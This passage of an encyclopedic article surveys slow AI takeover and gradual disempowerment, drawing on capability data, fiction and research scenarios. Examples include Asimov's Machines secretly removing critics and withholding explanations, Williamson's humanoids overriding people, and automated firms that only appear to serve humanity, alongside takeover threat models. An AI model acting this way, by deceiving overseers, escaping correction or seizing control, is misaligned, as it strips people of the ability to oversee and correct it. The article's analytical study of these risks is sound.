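# Slow AI Takeover and the Gradual Concentration of Power

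## What a slow takeover is and how it differs from a sudden one

A slow AI takeover is a hypothetical process in which humanity loses control of its civilisation to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or to a few people who command them, through many small steps that each seem reasonable at the time. It happens without a coup or a war, and control is not lost on any single day. In a sudden takeover, which most research on the dangers of AI has focused on, AI systems or people using them overpower governments and armies in one campaign.

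The steps of a slow takeover can be ordinary. In April 2026 Andon Labs, an AI research company, opened a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge of it. An agent is a program that works through a long task, choosing each action as it goes. According to Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness*, Luna had $100,000, a corporate card and a three-year lease. It could choose the stock, set prices and opening hours, interview applicants and hire staff. When one employee kept coming late, researchers at Andon Labs told Luna to look up the attendance policy it had written months earlier and assess whether the worker still suited the job. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and made the decision. Skyfall AI, a startup, wants to hand over strategy as well. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time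 CEO* (2026) describes the startup's plan to buy a company and give an AI system real authority to double the revenue.

The shop does not threaten anyone's control. After four months it was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, and one employee had to "boss the boss" because the agent forgot things. Andon Labs formally employs the workers itself and has promised, as Fortune (2026) reports, that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone, though the company qualified that promise with "for now."

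Suppose, though, that such systems become good at the work. A firm first has one sort its job applications, which saves the personnel office a week each month. It then hands over purchasing, because the system compares more suppliers than any buyer could. Some years later the managers notice that the system's investment plans do better than their own, and the board starts to approve them with little discussion. A firm that dislikes this may have little choice. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* imagines Hammer Co., whose owner would rather keep his staff but replaces them with machines after a competitor does so, since most customers just want the cheapest hammer. Every manager could defend every step. But if most firms take the same steps, and ministries and armies follow, they reach an outcome that none of them chose. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher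 interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), describes it as millions of reasonable decisions that add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything.

### Takeover, disempowerment and concentration of power

A takeover, slow or sudden, is a change that leaves AI systems, or a few people commanding them, deciding the course of civilisation, and that the rest of humanity cannot reverse. Both conditions must hold. Airlines let autopilots do much of the flying, but this is not a takeover, because the airlines could go back to flying by hand.

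Delegation means letting an AI system make, prepare or filter a decision that a person used to make. The definition includes cases like Luna's, where the system prepared the dismissal but did not dismiss anyone itself, because a manager who signs whatever the system prepares has delegated most of the decision.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, states and culture through many small steps, without a planned seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) introduced the term and distinguished two degrees of it. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have less and less say in how society is run. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is easy to miss because incomes may rise while it happens,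 and it weakens people's ability to prevent absolute disempowerment.

People could lose two kinds of control over institutions. Explicit control is steering institutions by voting, buying or striking. Implicit control is the influence people have because institutions need their work and consent. Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers who introduced the term, told CBS News that states need their citizens because citizens pay taxes and fight in the army. Explicit control depends on implicit control more than it seems to. A strike, for example, works because the employer needs the strikers. So elections and consumer choice could continue for a long time after they had lost most of their influence over institutions.

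Power concentrates when fewer people, firms, states or AI systems control a growing share of decisions and resources. This is a matter of degree. It happens without AI, and it often stops or reverses. A takeover is the extreme case, in which the concentration can no longer be reversed.

A slow takeover could end in three ways. First, AI systems could control the budgets, offices and weapons, and pursue goals that people did not choose. Second, a few people, such as the owners of a firm or the members of a ruling circle, could hold power through AI systems that do what once required the cooperation of millions, so they would no longer have to bargain with those millions. Third, the world might end up with nobody in control. AI-run firms, ministries and markets would keep competing and each system would carry out its task, but no person or machine could change the general direction.

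Under a strict reading of the definition, only the first two end states are takeovers, because in the last one nobody takes over. An ordinary citizen's loss of influence might feel the same in all three, but the remedies differ. A ruling circle can relent, quarrel or die out. An AI system in control would have to agree to give power back. If nobody is in control, there is no one to persuade or depose. One end state may also lead to another, since a small group that governs through AI has to delegate too, and its members could lose control in the same way as everyone else.

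### Words for how the process works

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies to AI a distinction that philosophers of risk draw between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe happens through one overwhelming event, while an accumulative one happens through many smaller harms that weaken society until it fails. Damp and woodworm can similarly weaken a house over years, and the gale that finally brings it down may be no worse than those it withstood before. Accumulative risk overlaps with gradual disempowerment, but it ends in a collapse set off by some triggering event, whereas a disempowered society might keep running smoothly and even grow richer.

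Feedback is positive when a change causes more change in the same direction, whether or not the change is good. A full restaurant attracts passers-by, who make it fuller. Negative feedback counters a change, as when a room cools and the thermostat turns the heating on. Much of the dispute about slow takeover is about which kind is stronger. Firms that profit from automation gain money to lobby for more of it, which is positive feedback. Workers who lose their jobs to automation can provide negative feedback by voting, suing and protesting, for as long as votes and protests still have influence.

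Path dependence means that the outcome depends on the order of early events, not only on which option is best. For example, if the first people to cross a new lawn walk around a puddle, later walkers follow the trodden grass, and the path still bends there long after the puddle dries up.

Lock-in is a state that has become very hard or impossible to leave. Everyone in a family may dislike the messaging service they use, yet nobody switches because everyone else is on it. A society might arrive at an arrangement that few people would have picked through path dependence, and then stay there because of lock-in.

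A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different state without further pushing. A chair tilted back slightly falls forward again when released, but past a certain angle it falls backwards on its own. Someone sitting in the chair can usually feel that angle approaching, but people in a society that delegates its decisions might not notice that they are nearing a tipping point. Boudreaux warns in the RAND interview that there may be no clear, dramatic moment when people lose their ability to decide.

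### How quickly a gradual process could run

In a gradual takeover, control passes in steps, however long they take. The steps could stretch over decades, or fit into a few years if AI systems become able to do each new job soon after the last. A loss of influence that was complete by 2035 would still be gradual. A takeover is sudden if control passes in a single act, even after a long wait, so a machine coup in 2070 would be sudden.

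How long the steps might take depends partly on how fast AI is improving. One common measure is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon would multiply by roughly 3.6, 7 and 17 in a year. The estimates are rough at the upper end because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

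A second figure concerns the use of AI to build better AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and found that its models' test scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, about 80% according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check these findings.

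If the finding holds, it is a case of positive feedback. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so produces more capable AI. He thinks the loop could still stall because experiments need computing power, which extra labour does not supply.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has published more detailed data that show more modest progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Those are large gains for seven months, but the agents still failed at about two thirds of the longer tasks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they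 be?* (2026), OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's and found only a small increase in how fast its models improve. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further and argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends suggest.

The kind of task matters here as much as its length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's newest results, from a test suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the results show steady exponential gains on tasks where a computer can check the answer and weaker performance on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests, its staff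 considered none of the designs useful. For the firm that hands over hiring, purchasing and then strategy, this suggests that AI is least ready to take over strategy.

All these figures measure what AI systems can do, not how much authority people give them, which also depends on laws, contracts, budgets and habit. But the figures undercut the assumption that the technology will progress slowly enough on its own to give people decades to notice and respond.

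Rapid progress also feeds the fear of a sudden takeover. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, expects that AI systems that had gone through such a feedback loop could quickly develop new weapons and overpower humanity in a conflict. Mother Jones, which quotes her, treats the idea that AI could overthrow a government within months as an outlier, and says the consensus among people with such worries is a few years. A slow takeover could also make a sudden one easier, because an AI system that already ran a country's supply chains and ministries would need much less force to seize the rest.

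### Four questions for every scenario

Stories and forecasts of slow takeover differ so much in setting that it helps to ask the same four questions about each. Hammer Co. can serve as a test case.

1. Who or what pushes the change? It may be an AI system with a plan, a group of people who want power, or a pressure such as competition that nobody directs. A useful test is to take the supposed villain out of the story and see whether the process would continue. At Hammer Co. it would. The owner is reluctant and the machines want nothing; the pressure comes from customers who buy the cheapest hammer.

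2. Why do people go along? They may gain from each step, fear falling behind, or fail to notice what is happening. The owner of Hammer Co. goes along because the alternative is bankruptcy, and his customers because they save money. His workers never agree to anything, and a fuller version of the story would have to explain why they and their unions, neighbours and representatives do not stop him. Scenarios are often thin at this point.

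3. Why can they not turn back? Unwillingness to pay the price of a return is different from inability, and only inability makes a takeover. Andon Labs could close its shop and bear the loss. Boudreaux gives three reasons why a whole society might be unable to do the same: AI systems already in control would have to hand power back, people would have lost the skills to take over the work, and removing systems from so many institutions would be very costly and complex. Only the loss of skills clearly applies to Hammer Co., and then only once the last people who knew how to make a hammer had gone.

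4. Where does it end? The answer should name one of the three end states and say whether people are relatively or absolutely disempowered in it. One automated hammer factory leads to none of them. The owner still owns it, the state can still tax and regulate it, and its former workers can still vote. To get from there to a takeover, a scenario has to show how the same thing happens in nearly every firm, and how the loss then spreads from the economy to the governments that could have intervened.

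## How fiction shows machines gaining control over generations

Writers described slow takeovers long before anyone could build a machine that makes decisions. Because their stories cover decades or centuries, they can show how one owner's choice spreads to a whole society and why the people who lose by it let it happen, which the example of Hammer Co. leaves out. The works differ most in the cause they give. In some, people come to depend on machines. In others, the machines look after people too well or outcompete them. A few writers worry more about whoever owns the machines. Iain M. Banks imagined a civilisation run by machines in which almost everybody is content.

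### Dependence

*Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that Samuel Butler began writing about machines conquering humanity while he was a sheep farmer on a remote New Zealand ranch. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, he applied Darwin's theory of evolution, then less than four years old, to machinery. Butler proposed that people take the place of nature in selecting machines, by keeping and improving whatever serves them best. He suggested that the pocket watch, which descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, might one day drive clocks to extinction. People also kept adding what he called "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expected to do for machines what intellect had done for humanity.

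Human self-interest drives this process. People accept each improvement because it helps them, and no machine has to want to rule. Butler thought people might even like the result. They would be to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live better than in their "present wild state". He expected the machines to be kind because they need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, build new ones. This dependence gives people implicit control, but Butler saw that it might not last. It would end once machines could reproduce without help, and he noted that people have an interest in making that happen.

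Butler ended his letter by demanding the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, humanity's servitude had already begun. That conclusion is premature, because people who refuse to give up their steam engines may be unwilling, rather than unable, to live without them. His only evidence that machines would eventually gain supremacy was the speed of recent progress. The letter is partly a joke, with a passage on the courtship of steam engines, but its argument about reproduction is serious.

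Butler expanded the letter into a novel, *Erewhon* (1872), in which a traveller visits a country that has taken the letter's advice. Four or five centuries before he arrives, Erewhon had better machines than Victorian England. Then a professor's book convinced the country that machines would supplant humanity. In the Project Gutenberg text, the Erewhonians destroy all machinery that has not been in use for more than 271 years, a limit reached through a series of compromises, and outlaw further invention. A long civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" follows and, by local accounts, halves the population. The anti-machinists win, but they invent several new weapons during the war because they needed the best available to fight.

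Erewhon turns back from mechanisation, and the reversal lasts. When the traveller visits, a former railway serves as a road, and scholars study old machines as harmless antiquities. A later chapter summarises a rival Erewhonian author, who regards machines as extra limbs that extend people's powers rather than compete with them.

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is set after a failed rebellion. Humanity lives underground, each person alone in an identical room where buttons supply food, music, medicine and conversation by screen. A Central Committee is supposed to run the worldwide Machine that provides all this. The bones of those expelled after the "Great Rebellion" still lie around the exits to the surface. The main characters are Vashti, a contented lecturer, and her son Kuno, who climbs out through a forgotten shaft and sees that people still live up there.

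Forster describes precisely how people lose control of the Machine. Its designers left full directions, and each of their successors mastered a portion. The better people knew their own duties, the less they understood their neighbours', until nobody understood the whole Machine. People also lose physical strength, because the authorities kill infants who seem likely to grow muscular. Then the Committee abolishes respirators, which ends lawful visits to the surface. A few lecturers complain that they have lost access to their subject, but they soon find that they can compile a lecture on the sea from earlier ones. The Committee announces such changes but does not really cause them. It yields to "some invincible pressure" that nobody can trace, and then a new pressure follows.

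In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the collapse begins with odd sighs in the recorded music. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it takes no personal complaints and that she must complain through the Mending Apparatus committee. Nothing improves, and people get used to the sighs, then to mouldy food and stinking bathwater. When the beds fail to appear, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and the public responds with sympathy. Some time later the communication system stops and the underground civilisation dies. This is an accumulative catastrophe in Kasirzadeh's sense. Complaints should have worked as negative feedback, but they led to no repairs, and the people who made them got used to the faults.

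### Care that nobody can refuse

The machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) are a problem because, unlike Forster's Machine, they never fail the people who rely on them. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, their takeover starts when a store opens with sleek "humanoids" from a distant planet in the small town where Underhill sells clumsy household androids. The next day, one of the humanoids calls on him and presses him to liquidate. The humanoids follow a Prime Directive to serve people and keep them from harm. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, they apply it so thoroughly that they forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new.

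The humanoids first spread through competition, then take control by following their directive. People accept them because the service is excellent. By the time the drawbacks are clear, the humanoids run everything and treat unhappiness as a medical condition, which they cure with brain surgery. Underhill's lodger, who invented them, tries to destroy the central brain that directs them. He fails, and after surgery he no longer believes he invented them. In a passage that Galaxy Press quotes, the terrified Underhill assures a humanoid that he is "perfectly happy" and that it need not operate on him. This is the most extreme form of relative disempowerment, in which AI is in control and people have every comfort but no say.

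Williamson traced the story's emotional force to his childhood on an isolated frontier, where adults tried to protect him from every hazard. Stoddard's appreciation of the story places it in a conversation among science fiction writers, who were already familiar with benevolent robots by 1947. Isaac Asimov had done much to create that kind of character, and he attributed the fear of robots mostly to ignorance and superstition, according to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*. Williamson saw a subtler threat in robots' eagerness to help.

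Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) shares much of Williamson's premise but comes close to the opposite conclusion. In 2052, supercomputers called the Machines manage the world economy and, according to Deseret News (2026), have ended famine, waste and unemployment. Then small errors appear. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* describes people losing their jobs because of wrong information from the Machines. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, links the errors to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and suspects its members of sabotage.

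Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, works out that the errors are deliberate. The first of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being, and the Machines have extended it to humanity as a whole. They conclude that humanity would suffer without them, so they ease their opponents out of influential posts, doing each no more harm than necessary. Nobody can check their reasoning without a machine's help because earlier machines helped to build the present ones, as Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary* points out. When Byerley asks the Machines about the errors, they reply, "The matter admits of no explanation."

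Byerley is appalled, but Calvin is not. She tells him that humanity never controlled its future, because it was always subject to economic and social forces it did not understand, and that the Machines at least act for its benefit. This is probably the best defence of machine rule in early science fiction, but it overlooks that Asimov's Machines target their critics, whereas a slump can ruin people whether or not they criticise the economic system. The Machines therefore remove the people most likely to notice if they stopped acting for humanity's benefit.

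### Economic competition

Machines can displace people without serving them. "The Second Renaissance", a two-part animated film in *The Animatrix* (2003), tells the prehistory of *The Matrix*. After a wave of violence against robot servants, the surviving machines establish their own country, Zero One. It makes better and cheaper goods than anyone else, and other nations' economies decline as its economy grows. Governments blockade it, refuse it a seat at the United Nations, and finally attack it with nuclear weapons. They lose the war that follows, and the machines use humans as a source of power.

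The first half of the film is the Hammer Co. story on the scale of nations, and no machine has to plan a conquest. The war makes the takeover irreversible, so the film starts as a slow takeover and ends as a sudden one. Human governments start the war while they are losing economic power but still have military power. Researchers who treat gradual and sudden takeover as separate dangers have reason to take this sequence seriously, since a slow loss of power can itself provoke a fight.

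*The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966), by the Swedish physicist and later Nobel laureate Hannes Alfvén, depicts a takeover without a war. Published under the pen name Olof Johannesson, it is written as a history from the far future that treats humanity as a stage in the evolution of computers. Computers take over administration and then government because society has grown too complex for officials and politicians, whom few people miss. A breakdown of the whole system later kills most of the population. The survivors rebuild it because they know no other way to live, and the new machines learn to maintain and reproduce themselves. After this step, which Butler thought remote, the machines have no practical need of people.

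### A few people ruling through machines

The machines in Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) have no aims. Engineers and managers automated American industry during a war, and a computer called EPICAC XIV now calculates how much of everything the country should make. People whose test scores are too low for an engineering or managerial career mostly choose between the army and a public works corps nicknamed the "Reeks and Wrecks". They have houses and appliances, but no work that anyone needs them to do. They still have explicit control through the vote, but it carries little weight without the implicit control they had when their labor was needed, and the elected president is a figurehead with no influence over the economy.

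The managers are less secure than they look, and one loses his job after designing a device that does it. A revolt eventually breaks out and crowds wreck the machines of one industrial city, but before the night is over some of the rebels are cheerfully repairing a drinks machine. Only their own pleasure in making things work stops them from giving up machines. Forster's Vashti fears much the same in the last minutes of her civilisation, when she predicts that "some fool will start the Machine again", though Kuno insists that humanity has learnt its lesson.

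Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) is set more than ten thousand years after the "Butlerian Jihad", a successful revolt whose name recalls Samuel Butler. Humanity fought for almost a century to destroy its thinking machines, and a religious commandment has since forbidden anyone to build a machine in the likeness of a human mind. In the novel, one character explains that people had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this allowed other people with machines to enslave them. Later films and novels have made it easy to picture the revolt as a war against robot overlords instead.

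In Frank Herbert's *Dune*, the ban on thinking machines holds, and specially trained people do the calculating. Yet an emperor, a few noble families and a guild with a monopoly on space travel own nearly everything. This suggests that any remedy aimed only at the technology may remove one means of domination without ending the domination itself.

### Rule by machines as a good outcome

Iain M. Banks published the first of his novels about the Culture, a spacefaring civilisation, in 1987. Artificial intelligences called Minds run its ships and enormous space habitats. People live for centuries without money, compulsory work or much law. In his essay "A Few Notes on the Culture" (1994), Banks argued that nobody there is exploited, because automated production leaves human labour as a kind of hobby. He also argued that such a society could stay free because ships and habitats in space can support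 themselves, which makes them hard for a central power to coerce, and because anyone who dislikes the arrangement can go elsewhere.

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, some people leave the Culture. When it goes to war in *Consider Phlebas*, a faction that opposes the war breaks away. The novel's hero fights for the other side because he regards the Culture as a society of machines with people attached. He has a point, because the AIs that run the Culture, called Minds, are so much more capable than people that people influence large decisions mainly because the Minds let them. Even those who leave usually travel on a ship that a Mind controls. Whether this counts as a takeover depends on whether people could take charge again if the Minds objected, and Banks never has them seriously try. He makes the Minds benevolent from the start, so the novels illustrate what good machine rule would be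 like but give little help with how to achieve it.

### Assumptions that recur

In many of these plots, the machines act as a single agent. One brain directs all of Williamson's humanoids, and Asimov's Machines all reach the same conclusion even though they serve four separate regions. With one agent, a writer does not have to explain how thousands of systems with different owners would coordinate. Banks departs from this assumption most openly in *Excession* (1996), where a group of Minds secretly conspires to provoke a war that other Minds do not want. Butler's account works just as well without any agent, because the machines gain control as millions of buyers select among them.

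Adoption is also suspiciously uniform. In Forster's world, Pekin is just like Shrewsbury, and every room on Earth has the same bed. If one region had kept its farms and respirators, it could have sent rescuers after the collapse. The people hiding on the surface are a small version of such a region. Erewhon, by contrast, gives up machinery while the rest of the world goes on inventing, and it survives only because mountains hide it. The ban would have been hard to keep if an invader had arrived with ordinary Victorian guns. Zero One and its rivals also differ in their use of machines, and in that film the difference causes the war.

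Most of these stories contain some resistance, though readers may not remember it. There is a civil war in *Erewhon*, a failed rebellion in "The Machine Stops", an opposition society in Asimov, a riot in Vonnegut and a crusade in Herbert. The resistance tends to come late and to take the form of violence or conspiracy. The stories hardly ever show ordinary resistance, such as a strike that wins a contract, a court that orders a firm to keep human staff, or a tax that makes a machine slightly less profitable. The Erewhonians' haggling over the number 271 comes closest, and Butler meant it as satire. Real opposition to machinery has often taken these ordinary forms, so fiction probably makes societies look more passive at first, and later more prone to violence, than they are.

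The stories also differ in how competent their machines are. Asimov's plot depends on the idea that an apparent mistake by the Machines must be intentional, because they do not make real ones. Forster's Machine, by contrast, decays, and Alfvén's network fails catastrophically before the machines finally prevail. Luna's losses as a shop manager suggest that a period in which unreliable machines hold real authority deserves more attention than most novelists have given it. The directive of Williamson's humanoids never changes, and the horror comes from that constancy. Few of these writers consider machines whose goals drift as they build their successors, though Butler's evolutionary picture gives reason to expect such drift.

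Writers who want a strong ending tend to make the new order permanent. It is permanent in Williamson's story, and Calvin expects the same in Asimov's. But Forster's lasts only until its maintenance fails, and Vonnegut's ruling class survives a revolt without addressing any of the grievances that caused it. Even Herbert's ancient empire falls to a new ruler within the novel.

Fiction about gradual change often begins after much of the change has happened. Vonnegut opens after the automation, Banks long after the Minds have taken charge, and Herbert ten millennia after the revolt. Butler's letter, Alfvén's mock history and "The Second Renaissance" describe the transition itself, but only in summary, with few individuals who have to decide anything. Williamson comes closest to showing a decision from a character's point of view, through a shopkeeper who can see what is wrong but still cannot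 pay his rent.

### What the stories do to readers, and what they can establish

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life free of work but fear becoming redundant. They hope that AI will fulfil their desires but fear that humans will become redundant to one another. They hope for power over others but fear that the machines will rise up. Cave and Dihal argue that whether people respond to a prospect with hope or fear depends on whether they think they will control the machines.

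Stories of slow takeover fall mostly under the two middle pairs. Vashti has plenty of ease and gratification, and has not noticed that she has become redundant and alone. The scheme helps explain why such stories disturb readers, since the hope and the fear come true together. But it depends on how the researchers sorted the works, and a survey of books and films cannot measure their effect on an audience.

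Cave, Dihal and Dillon make the stronger claim in *AI narratives* (2020) that the long history of such stories shapes how people develop, deploy and regulate AI. The researchers featured in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* likewise expect these stories to affect everyone's future. Such influence is plausible but hard to test, since people who seek out films about dangerous machines may have been worried already. *"Scary Robots"* (2019), by Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed a representative sample of the British public about eight common AI narratives. Only two, easier lives and longer lives, drew more excitement than concern. Respondents also felt that they had no control over how AI develops. The public shares the fears found in fiction, though it might have picked them up from the news or from work.

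As evidence about the future, a story can show that a sequence of causes is coherent, but not how likely it is, because the author decides what happens next. Forster's account of the complaints procedure is useful because each step follows from the one before, and a reader can look for the same steps in a real ministry. Butler and Williamson each later wrote a different account of machines and people, though neither had learned anything in between that changed the odds. Butler declared the supremacy of the machines certain in 1863 but had people defeat them in 1872. Williamson followed the bleak ending of "With Folded Hands" with a novel about the same humanoids that Kirkus Reviews found more hopeful.

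Vivid detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is. A plot with a shop, a lodger and a brain operation feels more real than a bare statement that machines might take over, but it is less likely, because every added event also has to happen. If a scenario needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have occurred, the chance of all five is about 33%. Other routes might lead to the same outcome, so the total risk of a takeover could be higher than the probability of any single story.

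## Researchers' scenarios of a gradual loss of control

Researchers' scenarios of a gradual loss of control contain little that would make a good film. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories, because films and novels have made them familiar. He called this "good-story bias" and advised giving boring hypotheses more credence. Correcting for this bias does not by itself make a slow loss of control likely. That depends on what could cause it, and researchers have proposed several causes.

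### Competition without beneficiaries

Bostrom distinguished catastrophes that end the human world with a "bang" from slower ones, which he called "whimpers". In one whimper, evolution gradually erodes humanity's potential or even its core values. Bostrom thought this mattered for present policy, even though it might take a long time, because near-term choices could commit civilisation to a course it cannot reverse. He described a related case in which colonisers race to settle space. Selection would favour those who use all their resources to send out more probes, and the race might be impossible to stop once it had begun.

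In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes how competition could do this. In his scenario, engineers learn to copy human minds into computers, and these "uploads" can duplicate themselves. Engineers then learn to split a mind into modules, such as arithmetic and language, and to connect modules from different minds. An upload that buys its arithmetic from a specialist firm gets more done than one that does its own. Before long, uploads also hire "executive" modules to make their personal decisions. Some refuse. Bostrom compares them to people who enjoy knitting their own cardigans, and over time these uploads lose out to more efficient competitors.

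Consciousness might not survive this process, because the most productive arrangement could be a vast colony of modules that has no experiences. Society would then have enormous wealth and nobody to benefit from it. Bostrom returned to this possibility in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where, as Kulveit and colleagues recount, he called it a "Disneyland with no children". He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious and their lives go well. In a second scenario from 2004, the workers stay conscious, but competition leaves them nothing except dull, incessant work.

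Bostrom argues that the centuries in which competition has coexisted with art, leisure and rising incomes may be a passing phase. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, and people today reproduce slowly and often want few children. A population of uploads could double in days. It would then outgrow any economy, and average income would fall towards subsistence. He also doubts that play and art would survive as displays of fitness, like the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can sustain. One reason is that an auditor could verify someone's abilities using fewer resources.

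Bostrom does not predict any of this. He sees no strong reason to think that such minds will or will not have an advantage in the future, and he argues only against trusting evolution to keep producing what people value. The scenario also depends on the unsettled question of whether competition would remove consciousness as a waste of resources or whether consciousness comes with intelligence.

He points out that conscious beings could lose a competition by running out of resources and dying, or by surviving without declining in number while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. The second outcome closely resembles relative disempowerment. He proposes a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could restrain the competition. But if a small group or an AI system ran the singleton and nobody could remove it, that would itself be a takeover.

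### Firms that trade only with one another

In "Ascended Economy" (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied the argument to companies, which already automate, whereas nobody can upload a mind. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, groups of automated corporations could form self-sufficient sectors of the economy, and some AI systems might in effect own themselves. For example, a mine could sell ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a maker of mining robots, which sells robots to the mine. Every firm in the loop has paying customers and can report a profit, but none of the customers is a person. At Hammer Co., by contrast, people who wanted cheap hammers still created the pressure to automate.

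The computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell tell a fuller version of this story, the "production web", in *TASRA* (2023). *TASRA* classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them, and the production web is in the class where nobody in particular is accountable. They give the "flash crash" of 2010 as a real example of that class. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

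The story starts with software that advises managers. It analyses a company's cash flow and messages, recommends more profitable decisions, and before long directs the staff itself. Another version, which can write software, begins to upgrade the original. Within a few years machines can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Living standards rise in nearly every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Like Hammer Co., companies that want to keep their human workers have to automate or close. Automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they negotiate faster. Eventually a group of automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and robotic manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need.

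These companies pursue a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, because their software learned its goals by imitating human executives. At first this works well for everyone. But auditors find no records that a person can follow, and even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for their basic needs. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen. In the best ending, people shut the companies down and endure decades of hardship, possibly including famine. In the worst, they go to war with the companies or die before they can organise a defence.

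Critch and Russell reduce the story to four steps:

1. AI spreads while it benefits its users.
2. Competition leads institutions to hand over control, because automation makes them faster and because automated firms prefer to trade with one another.
3. People fail to agree on when, and by how much, to slow down.
4. Once the loop has closed, the companies have no commercial reason to protect human well-being, and they become harmful.

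The first two steps describe ordinary business behaviour. The argument depends mostly on the third, for which the story offers little explanation. Critch and Russell themselves describe a case where people did agree. Regulators set rules for food and test it, even though nobody can taste a small amount of lead in a meal. The fourth step leaves out the state. A mine needs legal title to its land and someone to enforce it, so a government that still answered to its citizens could tax the loop or break it up. The loss would be irreversible only if governments had also become dependent on the web or lost the ability to act against it.

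A year later, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, will arrive before the end of 2029. He put the chance that humanity does not survive AI at 85%. This consists of a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result, and a 50% chance that they avoid this but then gradually cede control of the Earth as industry automates. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. His figures imply that if humanity avoids the early loss of control, it still has about a 77% chance of dying out through the gradual process.

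Critch expects that between 1% and 10% of people will tolerate humanity's replacement by machines, for reasons that include greed, shortsightedness, dislike of humanity and attachment to AI companions. These people would gain power by letting industries that serve machines, such as mining and freight, displace those that serve people, such as healthcare and farming. AI that obeyed them perfectly would help them do this, so the forecast does not depend on disobedient AI. Critch bases his view partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, some of whom told him that humanity should give way to AI. AI developers are not representative of the world's population, although they may have more influence over the outcome than most people.

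The percentages are Critch's own judgement and are not derived from a model. He also writes that he does not expect debate to change his AGI dates. In the comments on his post, one reader doubted that any technology capable of running an economy without people would leave them alive long enough for industry to displace them. Critch agreed about extinctions that finish within a decade, but his gradual scenario runs until 2050. Another reader noted that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power. If so, the main obstacle would be recognising the danger in time and agreeing on a remedy.

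### Measurable goals and systems that seek influence

While Critch and Russell focus on competition between firms, Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI do what people intend, starts from how engineers train AI. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) assumes that nobody solves "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. He then describes two ways things could go wrong, the first slow throughout and the second slow until its last stage.

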